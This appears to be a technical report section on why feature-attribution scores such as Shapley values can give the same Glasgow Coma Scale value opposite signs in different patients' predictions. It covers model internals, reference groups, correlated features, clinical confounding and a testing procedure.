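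Studies of the inner workings of language models support this view of negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models' attention moves information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Later layers build a representation of the whole phrase, which favours answers such as "mammal". The word "not" can't favour any answer by itself, because it applies equally to any concept. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) found a similar pattern in a small language model, where features for sentiment and negation had strong effects together but negligible effects alone.

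The models can process a negation and still favour the wrong answer. In tests by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, six open models shifted towards the correct answer for at least 95% of negated sentences, but favoured it only 45% to 58% of the time. Attention in later layers favoured words that often occur with the negated concept, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". A classifier with this fault might treat "no bleeding" partly as evidence of bleeding, and a positive score for "bleeding" would then correctly describe the classifier's behaviour.

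Interactions in language models go well beyond negation. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer cannot give each token a fixed score and add up the scores, except in trivial cases. The proof uses a text that repeats one word. An additive model would add the word's score each time the word appears. In a transformer, the attention weights sum to 1, so the model averages identical vectors and gets the same result for two copies as for ten. The proof leaves out the signals that mark each word's position. But when the researchers trained standard models, which include those signals, on artificial data that followed an additive rule, the models still gave nearly constant outputs for repeated copies of "perfect".

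Leemann and colleagues propose a simple approximation that gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s:

log-odds = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The log-odds are a weighted average of the tokens' values, and each token's weight depends on the importance of all the other tokens. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text, this formula predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

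With a weighted average, an entry's leave-one-out score can change sign even if the entry's value stays the same. If an entry has weight α and value v, and the rest of the note has a weighted average of R, removing the entry changes the log-odds from αv + (1 − α)R to R, so its score is α(v − R). In this invented example, "GCS 8" has a value of +0.5 and a weight of 0.2 in both notes.

| Rest of the note | Log-odds without "GCS 8" | Log-odds with "GCS 8" | Score |
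|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reassuring | −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Mostly alarming | +1.5 | +1.3 | −0.2 |

In the second note, "GCS 8" lowers the predicted risk because it is less alarming than everything else in the note and so lowers the average. Averaging alone can't explain the scores of the two patients at the start of the report. It would give the negative score to the patient at higher risk, but Patient B had a negative score and a predicted risk of only 3.6%.

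### A different reference

The next invented classifier has no interaction. It uses the GCS and nothing else:

log-odds = 1.6 − 0.3 × GCS

In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the reference group's mean, so its sign can change with the reference group. For a patient with a Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) score of 13, the log-odds are −2.3, a risk of 9%.

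| Reference group | Mean GCS | Starting value | Score for GCS 13 | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ward | 14 | −2.6 (7%) | −0.3 × (13 − 14) = +0.3 | −2.3 (9%) |
| Intensive care | 9 | −1.1 (25%) | −0.3 × (13 − 9) = −1.2 | −2.3 (9%) |

A GCS of 13 is slightly worse than usual on the ward and much better than usual in intensive care. Two patients with the same GCS can therefore get opposite signs for it if the hospital compares each with others in their own unit. Comparing patients this way is sensible, and Pardo and colleagues did so for their intensive-care patients.

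Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, show how easily an effect of the cohort's make-up can be mistaken for a property of the model. In their example, the model adds cholesterol, measured relative to a recommended limit, to fasting blood sugar, with equal weight on each. Cholesterol is spread evenly from −1 to 2 in the cohort and blood sugar from 0 to 3. A patient with 0 on both gets Shapley values of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, only because the cohort means are 0.5 and 1.5. If the cohort's cholesterol were spread evenly from −2 to 1, its mean would be −0.5 and the same patient would get +0.5 for cholesterol.

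In free text, the replacement words act as the reference. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and examined "plot is fun but confusing", which the model classed as negative. To score "plot" when "confusing" was absent, the method filled the gaps with likely words. The probability of a negative review was 0.035 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.515 for "practice is fun but brief". Compared with "practice", "plot" seems to make a negative classification much less likely, yet the ranking that Lu treats as faithful puts "plot" second among the words that support a negative classification. To address this, Lu favours replacements that give the model as little information as possible about the answer.

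A reference group can also combine with an interaction. In the invented classifier with the interaction of −3.0, suppose that everyone in the reference group has a GCS of 15 and that 90% of them are sedated. For an unsedated patient with a GCS of 8, the Shapley calculation gives

GCS first: 1.2 − 3.0 × 0.9 = −1.5

GCS after sedation status: +1.2

average: −0.15

Lowering this patient's GCS from 15 to 8 raises the predicted risk from 12% to 31%, but the impact score is negative because half the calculation is done before the patient's sedation status is known. A heavily sedated group is a poor comparison for an unsedated patient, and readers couldn't tell from the finished chart that it had been used unless the chart described the group.

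### Correlated entries

A reversed sign can even depend on an entry that the classifier does not use. The invented classifier, with log-odds of 1.6 − 0.3 × GCS, does not use sedation. Suppose the mean GCS is 12 in the whole cohort, 13 in unsedated patients and 6 in sedated patients. Two patients, one of them sedated, each have a GCS of 10. Both have log-odds of −1.4, which is 0.6 above the cohort's starting value of −2.0.

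The two common versions of the Shapley value divide this 0.6 differently. Interventional Shapley values draw replacements from the whole reference group (marginal replacements), while conditional Shapley values draw them from patients who match on the known features.

With the interventional version, the missing GCS always has a mean of 12, so the score is −0.3 × (10 − 12) = +0.6 for both patients. With the conditional version, the expected GCS changes once the method knows whether the patient is sedated:

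| Step | Unsedated | Sedated |
|---|---|---|
| GCS first | −0.3 × (10 − 12) = +0.6 | −0.3 × (10 − 12) = +0.6 |
| GCS after sedation status | −0.3 × (10 − 13) = +0.9 | −0.3 × (10 − 6) = −1.2 |
| Conditional score for GCS 10 | +0.75 | −0.3 |
| Conditional score for sedation status | −0.15 | +0.9 |
| Total | +0.6 | +0.6 |

A GCS of 10 is worse than expected for an unsedated patient and better than expected for a sedated one. The conditional score for the GCS is −0.3 × (GCS − midpoint), where the midpoint is halfway between the cohort's mean GCS and the subgroup's. The midpoint is 12.5 for unsedated patients and 9 for sedated ones, so a GCS of 10, 11 or 12 gets a positive score in an unsedated patient and a negative score in a sedated one. Sedation itself gets +0.9 because sedated patients tend to have a low GCS, even though the classifier never uses sedation.

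### The dispute over conditional and interventional values

Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions use the same predictions only when the features are independent, which is rare in medicine. Researchers have argued for years about which version to use.

The main argument against the conditional version is that it credits features the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist size of 25,535 people in a US health survey. They left BMI out of the model, but it still got conditional scores because it is correlated with the other features, and scoring it lowered the scores of those features.

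Sivill and Flach (2023) point out in *Shapley Sets* that the apparent importance of one feature relative to another can depend on whether the chart also lists a third feature that the model ignores. In the sedation example, dropping sedation status from the list would give the GCS +0.6 in both patients, so its sign would no longer reverse.

The interventional version tests the model on implausible patients, such as a heavily sedated one with a GCS of 15, and the model's response to them may be arbitrary. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe a related problem in fairness checks. Two models can agree on every realistic patient and still have very different interventional scores because they respond differently to unrealistic ones.

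Kumar and colleagues called the existence of two versions of Shapley values, interventional and conditional, an irreconcilable problem. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, with interventional values better for explaining a model and conditional values better for learning about the world through a model. They support this with two experiments. In the first, they explained a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's top-ranked features to the mean. This lowered the predicted risk much more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In the second, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes than the interventional ranking did.

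Ter-Minassian and colleagues think this division is too simple. Interventional scores still depend on the cohort, as the cholesterol example shows, and conditional scores describe real relationships only if the model has learned them. They recommend choosing a score to fit the clinical question. An interventional score measures how much the prediction would change, on average, if a random patient in the cohort who had already been given some of this patient's other features were also given this patient's GCS. A conditional score compares the average prediction for patients who share this patient's GCS and some other features with the average for patients who share those other features, whatever their GCS. To justify a treatment decision, they prefer a third version that adds features in causal order, but it requires a correct causal diagram.

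The interventional version seems the better default for investigating a reversed sign, because a doctor usually wants to know whether the classifier itself treats the GCS differently. If the scores are exact and the outcome, scale and reference group are the same, a reversed interventional sign proves that it does. A reversed conditional sign may mean only that a GCS of 10 is unusually good for a sedated patient. Oh recommends reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated. In the housing data, where latitude and longitude are closely linked, switching versions reduced the rank correlation between the explanations to 0.47–0.58.

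The software's name doesn't always show which version of the score it computes for a text classifier. Replacing removed words with a fixed mask token ignores correlations, as the interventional version does. Filling the gaps with a language model comes close to the conditional version, so the impact score for a GCS value can depend on sedation even if the classifier doesn't use sedation.

### A different outcome on the chart

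Some displays show support for whichever outcome the classifier predicts. Oh's method does this by default, since it explains the probability of the predicted class. Suppose an invented classifier predicts death when the risk is above 50% and survival otherwise, and "GCS 8" adds 0.8 to the log-odds of death in two patients:

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death | +0.5 (62%) | −0.5 (38%) |
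| Predicted outcome | Death | Survival |
| Score for death | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Score on a chart of the predicted outcome | +0.8 | −0.8 |

The classifier treats the GCS identically in both patients. The sign changes because the log-odds of survival are the log-odds of death multiplied by −1. A small change elsewhere in the record could move a patient across the 50% line and reverse every bar on the chart.

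With more than two outcomes, the chart for one outcome need not mirror the chart for another. *Prediction of American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* includes a figure with two charts for the same preoperative note, one for grade I (the healthiest patients) and one for grades IV and V (the sickest). Since the probabilities of all the grades must add up to 1, a word's scores across the full set of charts add up to 0. A word that supports grades IV and V must therefore count against at least one other grade, but not necessarily grade I.

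Middle grades can reverse a sign even when the chart always explains the same grade. In this invented example, a phrase shifts both patients towards the sicker grades:

| | Grade II | Grade III | Grades IV and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier patient, without the phrase | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Healthier patient, with the phrase | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Sicker patient, without the phrase | 10% | 60% | 30% |
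| Sicker patient, with the phrase | 5% | 45% | 50% |

On a chart for grade III, the phrase scores +15 points in the healthier patient and −15 in the sicker one. It mainly moves probability from grade II to grade III in the first patient, and from grade III to higher grades in the second. The same can happen with triage levels. A score for the combined probability of grade III or above would be positive in both patients.

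### Do Shapley values mislead about relevance?

A more basic objection is that a feature can have a positive or negative Shapley value even when it made no difference to the result. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define relevance using sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

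One of their examples is a logical rule with three yes-or-no features. With invented clinical labels, the rule flags a patient as high risk if the patient is sedated and has fixed pupils, or is not sedated and has a GCS of 8. It does not flag a sedated patient with normal pupils and a GCS of 8. "Sedated" and "normal pupils" are enough to guarantee that result and form the only minimal sufficient set, so the GCS is irrelevant.

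The Shapley value of the GCS is nevertheless positive. If all eight combinations of the features are equally likely, the rule's average output is 0.5, and this patient's output is 0. The Shapley values are −0.375 for the pupils, −0.25 for sedation and +0.125 for "GCS 8". In three of the six possible orders of adding the features, the GCS comes before sedation and raises the average output by 0.25, because the patient might still be unsedated. In the other three, sedation is already known and the GCS has no effect on the output.

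Conversely, a relevant feature can score 0. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that yes-or-no rules with such faults exist for any number of features above two or three. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the faults arise because the Shapley average includes some combinations that should not count towards an explanation. It concludes that any tool based on Shapley values is fundamentally flawed.

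The best reply is an argument that Ter-Minassian and colleagues made to earlier critics, which also applies here. They hold that Shapley values are "not inadequate" and that the trouble comes from misunderstanding what they measure. The +0.125 is correct as the average change in the expected output when the patient's GCS becomes known at a random point while the patient's features are gradually learned. It doesn't tell a doctor whether the GCS affected the final result for this sedated patient. A leave-one-out score measures that directly, and here it is 0.

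The reply successfully defends the mathematics, but much of the practical objection still holds, because few doctors who see a positive bar for "GCS 8" will think of an average over orders in which the sedation is sometimes unknown. The proofs, however, show that misleading cases exist, not how often they occur in clinical classifiers, and they treat all combinations of features as equally likely. Huang and Marques-Silva propose an alternative measure that gives irrelevant features a score of 0, but it requires a list of every minimal sufficient set, which is difficult to compute for a complex model.

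As a compromise, Sivill and Flach give interacting features one joint score. Their example is X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with independent features that each have a mean of 0 and a value of 1. All three get a Shapley value of 1, although resetting X₂ or X₃ to 0 changes the output by 2 and resetting X₁ changes it by only 1. Their method gives X₁ a score of 1 and X₂ and X₃ a joint score of 2. In the sedated patient with the interaction of −3.0, "GCS 8, sedated" would get a single score of −0.9, and the GCS would have no sign of its own. In a transformer, however, almost every word interacts with every other, so the method would put the whole note into one group unless the researcher ignored interactions below a threshold.

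## How one clinical value can mean different things in different patients

Doctors read the same GCS score differently in different patients. A score of 8 usually worries them more after a bleed inside the skull than after an overdose that will wear off within a day. When a classifier's response to the GCS score depends on the rest of the record, that dependence may reflect real differences between patients, but it may also reflect how hospitals treat those patients and write about them.

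### Equal totals with different mortality

Patient A's total of 8 consists of E2 V2 M4, but other patients reach 8 in other ways and die at different rates. Reith, Lingsma and Gabbe (2017), in *Differential effects of the Glasgow Coma Scale Score and its components*, combined two trauma registries, one from England and Wales and one from the Australian state of Victoria, with a large trial of steroids for head injury. For 54,069 adults with brain injuries, they had all three components as well as the total. These are some of the combinations that add up to 8:

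| Components | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| E1 V2 M5 | 927 | 21% |
| E2 V1 M5 | 377 | 21% |
| E2 V2 M4 (Patient A) | 310 | 29% |
| E2 V3 M3 | 62 | 34% |
| E4 V1 M3 | 44 | 43% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 1.1 in log-odds, as much as Patient A's whole impact score for "GCS 8". The bottom row includes only 19 deaths, but the differences across all the combinations are too large to attribute to chance.

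A higher total doesn't always mean a lower death rate. Among patients with E4 V2 M5 (a total of 11), 34% died. This was a higher death rate than in the top row, where patients had the same verbal and motor scores but their eyes were not open without prompting. Reith and colleagues did not adjust for age or other injuries, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A classifier trained on such patients could still learn to predict a higher risk for open eyes when the other scores are V2 and M5.

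*Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score* (2003) found a similar spread at a total score of 4 in a US trauma database of 204,181 patients. The table compares the paper's results with the pooled data.

| Components | Died, US database | Died, pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| E1 V1 M2 | 48% | 60% |
| E1 V2 M1 | 27% | 47% |
| E2 V1 M1 | 19% | 37% |

In both datasets, patients whose arms extended abnormally (M2) did worst, even though M2 counts as a better response than no movement (M1). One likely reason is that drugs or a spinal injury can stop a patient from moving even without severe brain damage.

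Studies vary in the totals at which they find differences. *Glasgow Coma Scale* (Teoh, Gowardman and Larsen, 2000) examined 1,390 intensive-care patients in Wellington, New Zealand. Mortality differed between combinations at totals of 7, 9, 11 and 14, but not significantly at 8. Because the patients were spread over eleven totals, the study could easily have missed a real difference at any one of them.

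For most patients, knowing the components adds little to knowing the total. In the registry from England and Wales, the total explained about 20.2% of the variation in mortality, and the three components together explained 21.1%. The components matter most for patients with unusual combinations, who have little effect on an average measure of accuracy.

Patients with the same GCS total can also have different levels of consciousness. Bodien, Barra and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Level of Consciousness*, studied 2,455 US patients with brain injuries and used published criteria to match each combination of component scores to a level of consciousness. Of 654 recorded totals of 8, 95% matched a minimally conscious state, in which patients show some awareness, and 5% a vegetative state. None matched coma, although doctors often treat a total of 8 or less as coma. Under these criteria, Patient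 A's combination would count as vegetative, while a patient who reaches for the source of pain would count as minimally conscious. The criteria use only the GCS components, so they can't replace a full examination.

### Sedation, breathing tubes and alcohol

A breathing tube prevents speech, and sedatives can suppress all three responses scored on the Glasgow Coma Scale (eye, verbal and motor). *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the scale's official website, advises staff who can't test a component not to enter a 1 or report a total, because the total would be too low and might make the patient seem sicker. For example, if a patient with a breathing tube has E2 and M5, entering V1 gives a total of 8, but without the tube the total could have been anything from 8 to 12.

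Of the 69,487 GCS assessments that Bodien and colleagues collected, 42% came from patients with a breathing tube.

Researchers handle missing or unreliable GCS scores in ways that can push a model's predictions in opposite directions. *Impact of Admission Route on In-Hospital Mortality*, a study from a South Korean trauma centre, classed every patient who needed advanced airway management as having a severe brain injury, on the grounds that the total GCS was unreliable in these patients. Li and colleagues, who built the X-MMP model of death in intensive care, filled each missing measurement with the patient's last value or, if there was none, with a preset normal value, and gave the model a marker for filled-in values. The first approach makes an untestable patient look very sick, while the second makes a patient with no earlier score look healthy apart from the marker.

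Alcohol can lower the GCS without any brain injury. *Deadly Partners*, a review of alcohol and trauma, warns that a falsely low score can delay treatment. It cites a study in which severely intoxicated patients waited 151 minutes longer than sober ones for a device that measures pressure inside the skull.

Whether drunk patients do better or worse after an injury is less clear, and the review describes contradictory studies. Takagi, Saitoh and colleagues (2024), in *Alcohol-Intoxicated Patients With Blunt Trauma and Head Injuries Have Better Outcomes*, analysed 17,823 patients in a Japanese registry and found better outcomes in the intoxicated patients. The GCS itself could explain part of such a result. If alcohol accounts for some of the low score, a drunk patient with a GCS of 8 will tend to have a milder brain injury than a sober patient with the same score. A classifier could learn this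 as an interaction between "GCS 8" and "intoxicated".

### Age and timing

Older patients can have a serious brain injury and a nearly normal GCS. In *The Increasing Age of TBI Patients*, a study from one trauma centre, patients over 65 had higher GCS scores than younger patients whose brain scans looked equally bad. The gap was wider among patients with worse scans. Among patients with a mild injury by GCS (13 to 15), 55% of those over 65 had a poor outcome at six months, compared with 6% of those aged 18 to 34. Frailty and other illnesses probably explain part of that difference, but a GCS of 14 is still much less reassuring in an 80-year-old than in a 20-year-old.

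A GCS score also describes only the moment of the examination. A total of 8 is an improvement for a patient who scored 5 yesterday and an emergency for one who scored 14 an hour ago. A classifier can distinguish these patients only if its input includes the earlier score.

Scores taken close together often differ too. In *Comparison of Prehospital Versus Arrival Glasgow Coma Scale Scores Among Trauma Patients*, Attride, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) compared ambulance crews' first scores with those from a South Carolina emergency department. The totals were identical in 63% of patients overall, but in only 46% of patients with a blood alcohol level above the legal limit for driving. The study can't separate real changes in the patient from disagreement between examiners. When a note contains both Glasgow scores, their impact scores may also differ.

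In *Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records*, Fernandes, Turley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict each patient's lowest GCS score of the day from that day's notes, using records from 145,897 patients in Boston-area hospitals. They found that some patients who deteriorated quickly and died had only one score for the day, a normal 15 from the early hours. In patients whose consciousness fluctuated, the GCS in the notes often differed from the lowest score in the hospital's tables. If enough such cases are in the training data, a classifier may learn that a normal GCS is weak evidence of low risk in some kinds of patient.

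### Impact scores for the GCS and brain injuries

Li and colleagues give some of the most direct evidence on whether a Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) score counts towards or against a prediction of death in a model that also uses clinical notes. Their model, X-MMP, received the GCS as structured data, not as words in a note. They calculated impact scores for 485 patients who died. A GCS total of 15 counted against a prediction of death, and totals from 3 to 7 consistently counted towards it, as a doctor would expect.

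They don't discuss totals from 8 to 14, a range that includes the "GCS 8" of the two invented patients. Reversed signs seem most likely there, because neighbouring totals differ little in mortality. In the combinations that Reith and colleagues list, 24% of patients with a total of 8 died, compared with 22% for a total of 9 and 23% for 10. When the total separates patients so poorly, whether it raises or lowers the prediction may depend on other entries.

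The X-MMP result is also limited because the researchers scored only patients who died, so it is unknown whether the same totals had the same signs in survivors. They describe all 485 patients as part of the test data, but their breakdown lists 121 deaths in the test data and 364 in the training data, so most of the explanations are probably for patients the model was trained on. The model also received the GCS components as separate inputs, and an eye-opening score of 1 was among the measurements that pushed its predictions most towards death. The impact score for the GCS total therefore covers only part of the examination's impact.

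A study of brain injuries shows how much a finding's impact can vary without changing sign. In *A hierarchical expert-guided machine learning framework for clinical decision support systems*, Farzaneh, Williamson and colleagues (2021) trained boosted decision trees on tabular data from 831 patients in a clinical trial. The model predicted whether patients would be dead, in a vegetative state or severely disabled six months after the injury, with an AUROC of 0.81.

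One of the model's inputs was compression of the third ventricle, a fluid-filled space deep in the brain that swelling or bleeding can squeeze shut. According to SHAP, this finding raised the predicted risk in every patient who had it, by between 3.97 and 6.60 percentage points depending on the patient's other risk factors.

Neither study reports how often the same GCS score raises predicted risk in one patient and lowers it in another, and neither used the GCS as text input. Fernandes and colleagues used text, but their model predicted the GCS rather than an outcome, and it gave each word a fixed weight.

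### How treatment changes the pattern

Hospital records show what happened to patients after treatment. If a dangerous condition brings faster or better care, it can look protective.

The classic example is asthma in patients with pneumonia, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

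In that model, asthma lowered the predicted risk for everyone. Asthma could instead lower it for some patients and raise it for others if the training data came from two hospitals and only one sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A classifier that could recognise each hospital from the layout of its notes might learn that asthma lowers the risk at the hospital that uses intensive care this way and raises it at the other.

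Farzaneh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their brain injury data. They switched the entry for active substance abuse on and off for each test patient and left everything else unchanged. Marking a patient as having active substance abuse lowered the predicted risk of a poor outcome in every case, by 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.2 at most, although other research links substance abuse to higher mortality.

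The researchers suggest several explanations. Patients with substance abuse were younger, had slightly milder head injuries and were more often victims of assault. They may also have received more aggressive care. The data can't show which explanation is right. The researchers warn that a hospital relying on the model might give these patients less care than they would otherwise get. They removed substance abuse and two other inputs with unexpected signs from the model, which left the AUROC on the test patients almost unchanged (0.805 before, 0.809 after).

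Doctors' choices can also make a treatment look more helpful than it is. In *Mining the contribution of intensive care clinical course to outcome*, Bhattacharyay, Caruso and colleagues (2023) followed 1,550 brain injury patients in 19 European countries. Their neural network used tokens made from structured records, not clinical notes, and updated each patient's prognosis every two hours. Drugs that prevent blood clots consistently improved the predicted recovery. The researchers think this is mainly because doctors give these drugs to patients with a lower risk of bleeding inside the skull.

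Treatment decisions can also make a bad sign look worse. Farzaneh and colleagues note that most patients with severe brain injuries who survive initial resuscitation die after doctors withdraw life support. If doctors withdraw it more often when the GCS is low, some of the deaths a classifier links to a low GCS result from those decisions. In the European data, the doctors' own early prognoses had the largest impact on the network's predictions. Bhattacharyay and colleagues say these prognoses may be partly self-fulfilling, though the prognoses may simply summarise the rest of the record.

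### Recording habits and writing style

Notes also reflect what staff decided and how they work. In one X-MMP case, the words that counted most towards a prediction of death included "unresponsive" and "dnr/dni", which stands for "do not resuscitate / do not intubate". Li and colleagues had removed words such as "die" and "dying" so that the notes wouldn't reveal the outcome, but they left this instruction in. Its positive score combines the patient's poor outlook with the instruction's effect on what staff will do if the patient's heart stops.

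A classifier can use words about equipment in place of examination findings. In the model that Fernandes and colleagues trained, terms for breathing tubes and ventilators were among the strongest predictors of a GCS below 13. The researchers had removed the names of sedatives and opioids so that the model would not classify sedation as coma. But patients on ventilators often receive sedatives, so the equipment words may have restored some of that information. The phrase "unable to assess" was also ambiguous, since staff may write it because of a procedure or because the patient is too unstable to examine.

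Writing habits differ between hospitals, which can make a model less accurate at hospitals where it wasn't trained. When the researchers trained the model only on notes from the Mass General Brigham hospitals, its AUROC on MIMIC notes was 0.90. They conclude that models trained at a single institution may not work well at others. Differences in patients and in writing habits could both contribute.

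In the European study, a missing education level worsened the predicted recovery, while a missing emergency room heart rate improved it. Bhattacharyay and colleagues don't explain either effect. Staff might not ask about education because a patient can't speak and has no family present, but they might also forget.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical doctor who writes long, detailed notes and sees an unusually large number of patients with severe depression. A classifier might learn to treat that writing style as a sign of depression. It would do well on that doctor's notes but could fail on a colleague's short notes about equally ill patients. The researchers had no clinical notes to test this on.

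Writing style is difficult to detect with word-level impact scores because it is spread over the whole note. Replacing long words with short ones wouldn't isolate it either, since many long words are medical terms and replacing them would change the content. Style could also affect whether another entry raises or lowers the predicted risk. If one doctor records a GCS only for patients who worry her and another records it for everyone, the same "GCS 14" may raise the predicted risk in the first doctor's notes and lower it in the second's.

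### Prediction and treatment

An impact score can faithfully describe a classifier whose predictions are accurate and still not show what a treatment would do. Bhattacharyay and colleagues call their own scores "merely associative" and advise against using their models to predict outcomes in practice. Changing the GCS in a record and rerunning the classifier shows only how that entry affects the prediction, because the patient's brain, treatment and chance of survival stay the same.

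At the trauma centre that Attride and colleagues studied, a GCS of 8 or less is enough by itself to trigger the highest alert. Suppose two hospitals treat similar patients with head injuries. The first calls its full trauma team only for a GCS of 8 or less, while the second calls the team for every head injury. Suppose also that the team cuts the risk of death by a third.

| | GCS 8 | GCS 9 | Score for "GCS 8" compared with "GCS 9" |
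|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the team | 30% | 26% | +0.20 |
| First hospital's records | 20% (team) | 26% (no team) | −0.34 |
| Second hospital's records | 20% (team) | 17% (team) | +0.20 |

A classifier trained on both hospitals' records that could tell the hospitals apart would give "GCS 8" a negative score in the first and a positive score in the second. Both scores would be consistent with accurate predictions, even though a GCS of 8 is equally dangerous and the team is equally effective in both hospitals.

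If the first hospital stopped calling the team for patients with a GCS of 8 because of the negative score, those patients' risk would rise from 20% to 30%. To measure the team's effect, researchers would need a trial or a careful comparison of similar patients treated with and without the team.

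## Testing whether a reversed sign is real

When "GCS 8" scores +1.1 in Patient A and −0.4 in Patient B, a developer or auditor can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the classifier or the scoring method. The table lists six steps, roughly in order of effort.

| Step | Result | Likely cause of the reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the settings of the two charts | The outcome, scale or reference differs | The charts, and perhaps not the classifier |
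| 2. Repeat each explanation with new random seeds | The sign changes between runs | Sampling noise |
| 3. Rewrite the GCS from 3 to 15 in each note | Risk falls as the GCS rises in both notes | The reference or correlated entries |
| | Risk falls in one note and rises in the other | An interaction |
| | Risk stays the same in one note | A truncated note, or the same fact elsewhere in it |
| 4. Exchange the suspected context | The GCS effect changes direction | An interaction with that context |
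| 5. Retrain the classifier with new seeds | Many retrained classifiers show no reversal | An accident of training |
| 6. Compare with outcomes in similar patients | Death rates show no reversal | A false pattern in the classifier |

A classifier can show a reversal that doesn't occur in patients. The first four steps establish whether the classifier responds differently to the same GCS in the two notes. Retraining shows whether the training data reliably produce that difference, and outcomes show whether the same pattern occurs in patients.

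### Comparing the charts

Both charts must come from the same version of the classifier and use the same outcome, scale, reference and unit of scoring. The invented charts for Patients A and B both start from −2.2, which is consistent with a shared reference but doesn't prove it, since two groups of patients can have the same average prediction.

Sarpong and Commey also ask researchers to report whether they normalised, clipped or smoothed the scores before display. Such processing alone can change a sign. For example, subtracting the mean from scores of +0.2, +0.5 and +1.1 gives −0.4, −0.1 and +0.5. The safest check is to recompute both charts from the raw output with identical settings. If the reversal disappears, the developer doesn't need to test it further.

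### Repeating the explanation

Many scoring methods use random samples, so the scores on a patient's chart can change if the method is run again. Suppose repeated runs for one patient give "GCS 8" a mean score of +0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 34% of runs will give a negative score. Two patients with this same distribution will get opposite signs 45% of the time, even though the classifier treats their GCS identically.

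Averaging 25 runs reduces the standard error to 0.02, which puts the 95% interval just above zero. But +0.04 in log-odds raises a 10% risk only to 10.4%, so "no meaningful effect" would still be a fair description.

Some methods, such as leave-one-out and LRP, have no sampling noise, so their scores are the same on every run if the classifier always gives the same output for the same text. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ten runs of TreeSHAP, an exact method for decision trees, gave identical results, while Kernel SHAP's results varied slightly. A prompted model that samples its answers at random adds noise whichever scoring method the developer uses.

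Studies of tabular data give some idea of how much a new seed can change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the score for age moved by a median of 0.0003 with Kernel SHAP and 0.0022 with LIME. The two methods use different units, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Feature rankings are easier to compare, and their correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

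*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found much larger changes in some settings. It explained a neural network's prediction for each person in tabular datasets five times, using a new background sample of 100 rows each time. On two small datasets, the feature that ranked first on average also ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. On a credit dataset with 45,000 rows, it ranked first in only 70% of runs, and the top feature differed between two runs 43% of the time. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable. These rankings ignore signs, so they can't show how often a feature's score changed sign.

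Five runs may be too few to judge whether an explanation is stable. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), the number of runs made little difference for LIME and SHAP overall, but five runs seemed to exaggerate the differences between features on one dataset.

Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a score is right. When the SHAP study replaced the random background rows with a few cluster averages, the runs agreed much better. On the credit data, however, the top three features then often differed from those obtained with the full background. The cluster averages are a different reference, so the scores were more stable but measured something slightly different.

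### Sweeping the GCS from 3 to 15

If the reversal persists, the developer can rewrite each patient's note 13 times, once for each possible GCS total, and record the predicted risk each time. The total, the components, any labelled lines and words such as "comatose" or "alert" all have to change together, because a note that says "GCS 15 (E2 V2 M4), comatose" tests how the classifier handles contradictions rather than its response to GCS.

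Each total also needs a plausible set of components. A developer can raise one component at a time from E1 V1 M1 to E4 V5 M6, so that no response gets worse as the total rises. There are only 120 possible combinations, so the developer can also test them all to see how much the choice of components matters.

The table shows an invented sweep for Patient A and three possible results for Patient B, in log-odds of death.

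| | GCS 3 | GCS 8 | GCS 13 | GCS 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Patient B, rising curve | −3.4 | −3.3 | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| Patient B, falling curve | −3.0 | −3.3 | −3.6 | −3.7 |
| Patient B, flat curve | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

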